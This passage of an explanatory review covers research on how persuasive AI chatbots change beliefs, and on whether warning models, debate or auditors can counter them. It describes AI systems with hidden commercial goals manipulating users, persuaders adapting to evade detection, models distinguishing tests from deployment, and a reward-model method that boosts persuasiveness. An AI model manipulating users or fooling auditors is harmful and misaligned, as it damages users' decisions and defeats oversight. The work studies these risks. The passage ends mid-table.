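# How persuasive AI systems change what people believe, and whether a second system or an auditor can counter it

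## What AI persuasion is, and who can stand between it and the user

AI persuasion occurs when an AI system changes a person's beliefs or choices by communicating with them. Most of these systems are chatbots that run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge bodies of existing text. People now ask chatbots for advice on money, health, work and relationships, and these conversations can change their views. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites what is probably the largest public study so far, in which views on political questions shifted by an average of around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

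Unlike posters and television advertisements, a chatbot persuades through a back-and-forth exchange, according to El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. It can adjust its approach to each reply, and over a long conversation it can persuade in steps too small to notice. Hardly anyone reviews these conversations afterwards, because there are far too many. The paper, mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, also supplied definitions that several later studies build on.

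### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence on a belief or action that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, which uses threats that leave no real choice. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's own decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. Simon reserves "persuasion" for giving reasons that people can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as something else. The broader usage is more convenient for studying AI systems, because one conversation often mixes rational persuasion with manipulation, and researchers can't tell from a measured change of mind which of them caused it.

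In an invented example, a customer asks the AI adviser in her banking app which of three funds she should buy. Fund A has the best expected return after charges, Fund B is a little worse, and Fund C is clearly the worst. The company that runs the adviser earns a fee on every sale of Fund C, and the adviser recommends Fund C.

The adviser might recommend Fund C by telling her that it has higher charges and a lower expected return than the other two, and that the company earns a fee on it, but that it is the only one that holds no oil companies, which she said mattered to her. That is rational persuasion, even though it sells the product with the fee. If the adviser tells her that the offer closes tonight and that most people her age have already bought, it is manipulating her. Whether those statements are true makes little difference, because they rely on hurry and conformity and give her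 no information about the fund. If the adviser falsely claims that Fund C has beaten the other two over ten years, it is deceiving her.

Now suppose the adviser shows her accurate figures for Fund C's three best years and leaves out the rest. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that deception need not involve falsehoods, and that most definitions are based on the intention to cause a belief that the sender thinks is false. By that definition, showing only the three good years is deceptive if the adviser intends to make her think Fund C is strong while believing it isn't, though it is unclear what "intention" means in a machine. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of the field, is more cautious. It says there may often be no bright line between rational and manipulative persuasion, and gives the selective use of facts as an example.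 That seems right, since even honest advisers select which facts to present. Economists have a mathematical theory, Bayesian persuasion, of how much a sender can influence someone by choosing which true evidence to reveal.

The fee raises a different problem. Suppose a comparison of all three funds is fair and uses no pressure or false statements, but favours Fund C at the end and never mentions the fee. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) treats hiddenness as one of the main marks of manipulation, meaning that the system pursues an objective the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) claims only that covertness is common in manipulation, and considers it neither necessary nor sufficient. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) builds on the 2024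 definitions and makes transparent goals part of rational persuasion. The stricter view fits the fund case better, because the fee is what the customer would most want to know when deciding how much weight to give the advice. A workable definition of manipulation therefore covers persuasion that works by misleading people, exploiting their weaknesses or hiding its purpose.

If the adviser hurries the customer into Fund C, something has gone wrong in how she came to decide, even if the fund then doubles. El-Sayed and colleagues call this process harm and distinguish it from outcome harm, the damage that follows from the changed belief or action. Rational persuasion can also lead to outcome harm, for instance when good reasons rest on incomplete information. Someone who watches the conversation can observe only the process, which is an imperfect guide to the effect. Across 10,101 participants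 and three subject areas, including finance, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how likely it was to succeed.

### Where the push comes from

A company that deploys a language model, called its operator, usually gives it a system prompt, which is text the model receives before the conversation starts and the user does not normally see. "Recommend Fund C where you can" would be an operator's instruction in such a prompt. An operator can also promote products openly. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) surveyed official documentation for the main assistants as of May 2026 and found mostly clearly labelled sponsored units, such as advertisements below ChatGPT's responses. It identified no publicly documented system with an open auction for sponsored content inside the generated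 answer. The fund adviser is therefore not an example of documented industry practice, but it would be easy to build. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) got ordinary commercial models to promote e-books covertly by instructing them to nudge shoppers towards sponsored titles.

A hidden goal is an outcome that the persuader has been set to bring about and keeps from the user. It can come from an operator's undisclosed instruction, but it can also arise without any instruction. If the company trained its adviser on old sales conversations and rewarded the ones that earned fees, the adviser might favour Fund C even though the prompt never mentions it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, warn of steering that enters through training or system design in roughly this way. Shen and colleagues list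 selling as one possible goal, along with keeping users dependent on the system, extracting their data, pushing productivity even when it harms well-being, and shaping their opinions.

Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, doesn't require a goal of this kind. El-Sayed and colleagues link it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. If people reward agreement, the model learns to agree. Suppose the customer starts by saying she has a good feeling about Fund C. A sycophantic adviser praises her choice, but would have praised Fund A just as warmly if she had named that instead. Her conversation looks much the same as one with a fee-driven adviser. To tell the two apart, somebody has to ask again as a customer who prefers Fund A and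 see whether the recommendation changes.

### The intermediary and its four options

The persuader is the AI system that tries to change a person's belief or choice, and the user is that person. An intermediary is any third party, human or AI, that stands between them and tries to inform or protect the user. An intermediary has four main options.

An intermediary can disclose facts about the persuader, such as that the adviser earns a fee on Fund C. Whoever writes the notice doesn't need to know what the adviser will say, but the customer has to decide what to do with the information. Smith and colleagues point out that this is harder than with misinformation, because a reader of a false story can be given the correct facts, while nobody has an equally ready answer for a user who learns that her adviser is manipulating her.

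A warning responds to the conversation as it happens. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested one in a setting very close to the fund example, where participants chose among three simulated funds with different payoffs and broker fees. On each turn, the AI broker writes to the participant. A second model, the warden, then reads the exchange and either sends the participant a private note or stays silent before the participant replies. Unlike many AI safety tools, the warden cannot block or rewrite anything, because Wachowiak and colleagues wanted the decision to stay with the user.

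Arguing back goes further, because the intermediary makes its own case to the customer for why Fund A beats Fund C. In the formal version, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides. The drawback is that two parties are now trying to change the customer's mind, and she may know no more about the intermediary's motives than about the first party's.

An audit happens outside any one user's conversation. An auditor could pose as a thousand different customers and count how often the adviser recommends Fund C to people whom Fund A would serve better. No customer has to notice anything for this to work, but the audit helps customers only if somebody with power over the adviser, such as the company or a regulator, acts on the finding.

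### What the intermediary can see

Most intermediaries have only partial information. In the fund case, the relevant information is the transcript, the adviser's instructions, the facts about the funds, and the model's internals.

A warning model that has only the transcript can flag the line about the offer that closes tonight, but it can't detect the fee or check whether three good years are typical of Fund C. Manipulation can also be hard to identify from the text itself, as Smith and colleagues found when they built DISARM, an interface that labels manipulative replies and names the hidden incentive behind them. They first tried to infer tactics and incentives from the text. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with kappa values between 0.35 and 0.49 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A language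 model's labels barely agreed with theirs, at 0.01 to 0.11. The team abandoned the classifier and instead gave the interface the manipulative agent's own plan for each reply, which a real intermediary could not count on getting. Part of the difficulty probably lies in the task, since naming the exact tactic is harder than noticing that something is off. Still, if two people who know the categories disagree this much, the text often doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer.

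Reading the adviser's instructions would settle the matter if they contained the sentence about Fund C, but it would not reveal sycophancy or a goal that came from training.

The usual scales of access describe only the AI system, which makes the facts of the case easy to forget. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sets out such a scale. A black-box investigator has inputs, outputs and outwardly observable behaviour. Grey-box access includes the logs and system prompts, and white-box access extends to the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. The scale does not cover facts such as the expected return of Fund C. An engineer with all the weights might not know which fund is the worst, but a modest warning model with the three fact sheets would immediately detect that the recommendation is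 odd, even if it could not explain why.

Access to a model's internals matters most when its goal is not written down anywhere. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an earlier auditing game in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team that could only query the model did not. This is only one game, and the successful team had both the weights and the data, so the comparison does not show which made the difference.

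*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that no single actor sees everything, because internal teams have the deepest technical access while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. In the fund case, the company has the instruction on file but has the least reason to show it to anyone.

### Persuaders that adapt

A fixed persuader behaves the same way whether or not an intermediary is present. If its best argument is that the offer closes tonight, a warning model that recognises this argument will keep working against it. An adaptive persuader changes its behaviour in response to the intermediary's presence. In this example, it would drop the deadline and cite the three good years instead.

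This persuader is harder to counter because it moves second. The intermediary must first choose a way to detect manipulation, and the persuader then picks the most effective approach that evades it. A high detection rate against past tactics is therefore weak evidence of how well the intermediary will detect new ones.

Something similar happened in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, where one in five titles was sponsored. When the models were instructed to persuade, 61.2% of shoppers chose a sponsored book. When the models were also instructed to hide the attempt, the figure fell to 40.7%, which is about half the effect once the 20% expected by chance is subtracted. Shoppers' accuracy in identifying the promoted titles also fell by about half, from 17.9% to 9.5%. This only hints at how adaptive persuaders might behave, because the models were told to hide, and they were hiding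 from shoppers with no intermediary present. The warden experiment isn't a direct test either, because the warden's notes went only to the participant, and the broker could respond to them only through what the participant wrote next.

Auditors face the same problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Companies can adapt to audits too. For example, Goyal and colleagues study a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. A bank that recognised the auditor's test accounts could have the adviser recommend Fund A to all of them.

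In the extreme case, the adviser writes only what an honest adviser who sincerely preferred Fund C might have written. No reader, however capable, can tell the two apart from that one conversation. The intermediary still helps, because the adviser can no longer steer customers to Fund C when there is no plausible honest case for it. Checking the adviser's claims against the fund's real figures, or comparing a few hundred of its conversations, would further reduce the number of customers it could steer.

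## How a change of belief is measured

A customer who buys Fund C after talking to the adviser might have bought it anyway. Nobody can observe what she would have done without the conversation, so researchers use randomised experiments to estimate the conversation's effect on groups of people. They use the same method to test whether a warning or label protects people.

### The experiment, step by step

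*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a typical procedure to compare AI systems with human persuaders on British policy questions. Participants first answered three questions about a policy stance on scales from 0 to 100, and the average gave their starting attitude. Software then randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards everyone answered the same three questions again, and the team invited them back for another round five to ten months after the conversation.

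Participants are assigned at random to the persuader or to a neutral chat, so the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. The control group has a neutral chat because, if it simply waited, a difference at the end might come from spending 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot, whatever it argued.

### From a shift to an effect

People's ratings can change between two surveys without any persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied conversations in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories, and analysed only people who rated their own theory at 50 or higher out of 100. The average starting rating was about 81. Because ratings vary from one moment to the next, a group selected for high ratings will include some people who happened to answer high that day and will answer lower next time, an effect called regression to the mean. In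 the second of the two experiments, belief fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed their theory with the AI and by 1.4 points in a control group that discussed something unrelated, such as cats versus dogs. The control group was needed to show that very little of the 14.6-point fall would have happened without persuasion.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. People who talk to a persuader move from an average of 50 to 60, while the control group moves from 50 to 52. The before-and-after shift is 10 points, but about 2 of those would have happened anyway:

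(60 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 8 points

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's ratings spread around the average. If the effect is 8 points and the standard deviation is 25, the effect is 8 / 25 = 0.32 standard deviations. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, the average treated person would score above about 63% of the control group.

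With 100 people in each group, the estimate of 8 points has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the data are consistent with a true effect anywhere from about 1 to 15 points. With 1,000 in each group, the margin falls to about 2 points. Adjusting for each person's starting rating narrows the margin further, by about 40% if first and last ratings correlate at 0.8. Hackenburg and colleagues make this adjustment with a model that predicts the final rating from the first rating, the issue, the assigned group and the number of earlier conversations. The effect is the part of the prediction that depends on the group.

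Effects in standard deviations can be hard to compare because they depend on which standard deviation the change is divided by. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, ratings in the main treatment group had a standard deviation of 15.6 before the conversation, when the entry rule kept everyone in the upper half of the scale, and 24.6 afterwards. Belief fell by 10.9 points, which is 0.70 of the first standard deviation and 0.44 of the second. The paper reports 0.54, using the average of the two. For its second experiment it reports 0.88, but that figure compares treatment with control and uses only the smaller standard deviation from before the conversation. When two studies use the same scale, it is usually safer to compare changes in points.

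An average also doesn't show how the change is distributed. An effect of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8, or that one person in five moved by 40 and the rest did not move. Costello and colleagues therefore also counted the people who crossed the midpoint of the scale. In the second experiment, 23.1% of those who began on the "true" side ended on the "false" side after discussing their theory, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

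### Choices, money and accuracy

Many outcomes are yes or no, and researchers often report effects on them as odds ratios. Suppose 60 of 100 treated customers buy Fund C, and 40 of 100 in the control group do. The odds of buying are 60 to 40, or 1.5, for the treated group and 40 to 60, or 0.67, for the control group. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25, where 1 would mean no difference. The treated customers were 1.5 times as likely to buy (60% against 40%), not 2.25 times, because an odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities.

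The share of people who make the steered choice is simpler to interpret, as long as the share expected without steering is known. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the expected share was 20%, because 20% of the titles were sponsored. A shopper might still pick the promoted book just to go along with the chatbot, so the team also offered shoppers a cash alternative to the book they had chosen. Those whom the chatbot had tried to persuade valued their choices at least as highly as those who had only seen sponsored books placed in the results. This suggests that the persuasion had created some real interest in the books.

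Researchers can use donations to test whether people will back their answers with money. In one of the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average than the control group. A donation is harder to fake than a rating, but £1 is a small sum, and people may behave differently when they have more money to lose.

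None of these measures shows whether the persuader told the truth, so a study that reports only changes of attitude could give an honest persuader and a dishonest one the same score. Hackenburg and colleagues checked accuracy separately with an automated procedure that extracts every checkable claim from a conversation and searches the web for evidence on it. Asking the participants would not have worked, because the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means none).

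### Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published nine experiments that measured both participants' beliefs and actions and the behaviour of the model, Gemini 3 Pro. The 10,101 participants came from crowd-working platforms in the United Kingdom (3,590), the United States (3,749) and India (2,762), and the experiments covered public policy, finance and health.

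In the policy experiments, participants gave their view on a national question such as police use of live facial recognition. They could later sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided a hypothetical sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a stable fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see a financial adviser or stake bonus money on their strategy. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer risks, and could ask for a health adviser or give up bonus money for a trial pack. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

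About a third of participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model that had the hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. These conversations ran for at least five exchanges. The remaining third turned over information cards instead of talking to a model, and the cards also favoured one side.

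The team used two yes-or-no measures of belief. If the persuader opposed a participant's starting view, success meant pushing them across the midpoint. If the persuader shared that view, or if the participant began at exactly 50, success meant moving them at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. This second threshold is demanding enough that someone who goes from 50 to 60, like the average treated person in the invented example, counts as unmoved.

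The table gives odds ratios relative to the cards. The first number in each cell is for the model instructed to manipulate, and the second is for the model given only the goal.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
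| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In public policy, both versions of the model had larger effects than the cards on both measures of belief and on petitions. In finance, both had larger effects on belief and on money staked. In health, the only reliable advantage over the cards was that the version instructed to manipulate flipped more beliefs. The other version strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Neither version differed reliably from the cards in its effect on donations to campaign groups, requests for a financial adviser or either health action.

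The AI appears most persuasive in finance partly because the cards did badly there. Cards that supported a participant's existing preference strengthened it in only 17% of cases in finance, against 47% in policy and 58% in health. The model instructed to manipulate strengthened it in 49%, 56% and 59% of cases respectively. On this measure, the AI's absolute success was no greater in finance than elsewhere, and the large odds ratio reflects the cards' poor results. The same model did flip beliefs most often in finance, succeeding with 65% of participants, against about 49% in policy and 55% in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that differences between the cards may explain some of the pattern. The health cards took the form of reviews from a focus group, which may have appealed to people more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

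The cards were themselves one-sided persuasion, so the study measures how much influence a conversation adds beyond theirs. No group received balanced information or none at all, so an odds ratio near 1, as in the health results, shows that the AI had little more influence than the cards. It doesn't show that the AI had little influence overall.

Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to act or commit money in policy and health, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one region may not carry over to another. That caution is sensible, but the comparisons pooled the AI groups with the card group, and the policy questions differed between countries. The results therefore show that people responded differently to the experiment as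 a whole, but can't establish that the AI itself had a different effect in India.

### How often a model manipulates, and how well it works

Akbulut and colleagues use "propensity" for how often a model uses manipulative tactics and "efficacy" for the resulting change in beliefs or behaviour. To measure propensity, they had a second language model read the policy conversations and mark each response that contained at least one of eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. It marked 30.3% of responses from the model instructed to manipulate and 8.8% from the model given only the goal.

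One version used the tactics more than three times as often as the other, but there was no detectable difference between their results on any of the four policy measures. Within individual conversations, participants were less likely to move toward the model's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it had maligned a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media.

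These correlations are weak evidence that fear backfires. A model may use fear because a participant is already resisting, and the team did not correct for the number of correlations it tested. Detection was also imperfect, since the judging model agreed with experts on about 95% of clear cases but with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to be difficult. The comparison between the two versions is stronger evidence because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. It suggests that counting manipulative phrases is a poor substitute for measuring the effect on people, at least for this model and these policy questions.

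The efficacy figures include people whose beliefs shifted because of a good argument, so they don't measure manipulation alone. The paper gives this reason for using the term "persuasive efficacy", although elsewhere it calls the same measure "manipulative efficacy".

### Threats to validity

The effect measured in a well-run experiment may not hold outside it. Participants are usually paid volunteers from online panels, and people who would never agree to such a conversation may react differently. Of the 2,082 people who began the second survey by Costello and colleagues, 903 remained in the analysis. Most of the others left before the AI conversation, for instance because they were using a phone or had described nothing that counted as a conspiracy theory. Exclusions at that stage don't bias the comparison between groups, but they narrow the population the result describes.

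Dropping out after the conversation has begun is more serious, because the people who leave may be those whom the AI annoys. In the same experiment, 5.1% of the main treatment group and 2.4% of the control group dropped out. When the team reran the analysis on the assumption that nobody who left had changed their mind, the effect fell only from about 13 points to 12.5, so uneven dropout was a small problem here.

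Requiring participants to converse with the persuader probably inflates estimates of real-world influence more than any feature of the sample does. The experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) required at least three exchanges, and Akbulut and colleagues required five. Outside a paid survey, people can leave whenever they like. If a conversation moves people by 8 points but only one in ten of the target audience would have it, the average effect on that audience is 0.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that conversations as long as theirs would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. Field experiments on ordinary use, one of which ran for eight weeks, come closer to measuring both exposure and effect.

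The choice of topics pushes results in the same direction. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested whether disclosure weakens persuasion, and deliberately used issues on which chatbots had already produced fairly strong effects. That was reasonable, because the test needed some persuasion for disclosure to reduce, but it makes the size of the persuasive effect unrepresentative. Hackenburg and colleagues let elite debaters vote for the stances they expected to argue most persuasively, and every group of persuaders in the study then argued for those stances. The funds and supplements in the DeepMind study were invented, so participants could have had no long-standing loyalty to them, which may have made their preferences easier to shift.

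Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. A control group doesn't remove this problem. If the control group chats about cats and the other group hears an argument for a tax policy, only the second group can easily guess the expected answer and has a reason to report a new opinion on the policy.

The available checks suggest that participants' wish to give expected or respectable answers does little to distort the measured effects. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a 2019 test of more than 12,000 people in which telling participants the hypothesis did not change the effects. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment that did not involve AI, used official turnout records to identify the 28% of participants who falsely claimed to have voted. The measured effects were nearly the same for them as for those who answered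 truthfully, although people who misreport voting are presumably keener to give respectable answers.

Costello and colleagues checked whether their rating procedure distorted the results. Participants normally wrote out the evidence for their theory just before rating it, and the statement they rated often contained that evidence. A lower rating might therefore mean only that they had given up a detail. The reduction was about as large when people gave their first rating before writing out the evidence, and when the statement left the evidence out. However, each comparison was likely to detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the full effect, so smaller distortions could have gone unnoticed.

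Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as inattention or a wish to please. That is a fair argument about the part of the effect that lasted, but most of the effect faded. Among people who returned after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

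Effects have lasted better in studies with shorter follow-ups. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) still found an effect after five weeks, and in earlier work by Costello and colleagues the reduction in conspiracy beliefs persisted for two months without substantive change. Some experiments, such as the one in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), measured only the immediate effect. The subject may explain the difference as much as the delay does, because people keep hearing arguments from both sides about policy but may seldom meet a detailed rebuttal of their conspiracy theory, or a fresh defence of it. How much the fading protects a person depends on when they act. A voter who changes her mind in spring may have drifted back by autumn, but the customer in the banking app can buy Fund C within minutes.

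## What makes conversational AI persuasive

Some chatbots change minds more than others, and the cause could be the model's size, its training, its instructions, what it knows about the user, how much information it supplies, or how fast it writes. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared most of these in three experiments on British adults. The experiments involved 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Participants discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers randomized which model each participant met, which persuasive strategy the model's prompt described and whether the model had personal information about the participant, so they could estimate the effect of each separately.

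Conversations with AI persuaded people more than written messages did. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people by 6.1 points on the 100-point scale, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 3 points more. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but a gap of 3 points is easy to miss in a smaller study.

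### Model size

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computation used in its initial training. Larger models usually also receive better training afterwards, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. The team therefore gave a set of open models, whose weights anyone can download, the same further training in ordinary conversation. Among these models, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of 1.8 points in persuasiveness.

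Among commercial models, which their developers finish training in different and undisclosed ways, the gain was only 0.3 points for each tenfold increase in computation (95% interval −1.2 to 1.9). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3, although both are probably much larger models. Across all the models, the gain was 1.6 points per tenfold increase, so a model with a hundred times the computation of the largest ones then available would gain about 3.2 points, if the trend continued that far.

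### Training for persuasion

Post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to produce text, can greatly affect how persuasive the model is. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, slightly more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI may not have been trying to change persuasiveness, and it hasn't disclosed what it did change, so we don't know which part of post-training made the difference.

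The team also tried two methods of its own. The first was to train models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This raised persuasiveness by 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The second method used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations in which they knew how much each participant's belief had changed, so that it could predict this change from the conversation so far. They did not train the persuader itself any further. Each time a new participant wrote something, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point change in belief that the open Llama models achieved without it.

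For commercial models the average gain was only 0.6 points. Their drafts may be more alike, which would leave the reward model less to choose from. But the method made a Llama model with only 8 billion weights at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model that small can run on a good laptop, where no AI company can supervise its use. The method needs thousands of conversations with known outcomes, but the company behind the fund adviser would already have those in its sales records.

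### Prompts, and differences between models

Changing the prompt requires no training, and in the 2025 experiments it worked about as well as the reward model did on open models. Of the eight prompts tested, the simplest, which only instructed the model to be as persuasive as it could, produced an effect of 8.3 points. A prompt that asked for plenty of facts and evidence produced 10.6. Moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing, both did worse than the simplest prompt. Political scientists think well of both techniques, and they may still work well for human campaigners, since the experiments tested only how these models carried them out.

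The information prompt did not make every newer model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants on the American minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. They measured how many more people took the chatbot's side than in a placebo group. In the second experiment, from November 2025, the information prompt raised this difference from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 10.4 to 13.7 for Grok 4. It lowered the difference from 15.9 to 13.6 for Google's Gemini 3 and from 20.4 to 11.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of up to 5 points, but GPT-4.1 had shown a similar drop in the first experiment, where the estimates were much more precise.

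With both prompts combined, Claude was the most persuasive model in each experiment and Grok was the least. Chen and colleagues treat this ranking as stable, and it held across both issues. But GPT-5 with the simple prompt did as well as Claude with the information prompt, so anyone who tries a few prompts first could probably erase the difference between the two models. A ranking of models by persuasion risk should compare each model with its most persuasive prompt.

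The first experiment also compared the chatbots with campaign advertising. On immigration, the chatbots won over 20.3 percentage points more people than the placebo did, and a video of 30 to 60 seconds won over 13.5 points more. The minimum-wage video failed to display, so Chen and colleagues used a figure from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the samples. The video's estimated effect was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The comparison favours the chatbots in one respect, because a typical conversation took much longer than a short video, with seven turns and more than 600 words from the AI.

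To find out why the information prompt had failed, the team had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten strategies. Heavier use of named sources and numbers had no detectable association with a change of opinion. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the participant sign a petition, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 used them unusually often with the simple prompt. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak evidence about causes, because a chatbot may suggest a petition only once the person already seems convinced.

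### Facts, and voters in three countries

Information could still matter even if asking for more of it doesn't always help. In the 2025 experiments, models that made more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the experimental conditions. However, the researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for facts may also change a chatbot's tone, the length of its replies and the order of its arguments.

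Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested the role of facts more directly by removing them from the AI's arguments. Each participant talked to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. The experiments had 2,306 participants in the United States, 1,530 in Canada and 2,118 in Poland. The main results compare the two AIs with each other rather than with a neutral group, so a 10-point gap could mean that each AI moved people 5 points toward its candidate.

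The gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland, but it fell to 4.2 and 2.2 when the AIs were instructed to avoid facts and evidence. In the *Peer Review File* (2025) that accompanies the article, a referee objected that the evidence on strategies in an earlier version, which covered only the United States, was correlational. The Canadian and Polish experiments answer that objection because they randomly assigned which participants talked to an AI instructed to avoid facts.

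Chen and colleagues also suggest that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation generally. That seems plausible, since an AI discussing a candidate's tax policy without mentioning facts will probably sound evasive. The two sets of results can both be right, because removing nearly all the facts makes a chatbot much less persuasive, while asking for even more facts helps some models and harms others.

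In the United States the gap between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump AIs was only 2.9 points. Most Americans already knew a great deal about both candidates, and many had fixed opinions of them. The same project also tested a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Among participants without extreme views, those who heard the case for it ended 22.7 points above those who heard the case against. Part of the contrast comes from the design, because this group had only 193 people and excluding extreme views left those with room to move in both directions. Still, people probably move further when they know less, and a customer choosing among three unfamiliar funds is more like the Massachusetts voters than like people choosing a president.

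The conversations also changed how people said they would vote. In Canada, the share intending to vote for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, was 9.8 points higher after talking to the AI that supported him than after talking to the opposing AI. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Knowing this did not prevent the persuasion from working, though the experiments can't show whether a concealed attempt would have worked better.

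### Personalisation

Many people's main fear about AI persuasion is that a system that knows their personality and politics will find the argument they can't resist. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) explains that microtargeting, or tailoring a message to a person or small group, used to require costly profiles and a separate message for each target, and that language models may remove both limits. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an earlier version of that paper among works that stress the power and danger of personalised AI persuasion, but they also cite works that found limited effects or none.

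Microtargeting also works only if different arguments persuade different people. Suppose argument A moves young people by 10 points and old people by 8, while argument B moves young people by 8 and old people by 10. If the two groups are the same size, sending A to everyone moves people by 9 points on average, and sending each group its better argument moves them by 10, so targeting by age gains one point. If A worked best for both groups, targeting by age would gain nothing.

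The experiments below compared personalised persuasion with a version that lacked it.

| Study | Personalised version | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
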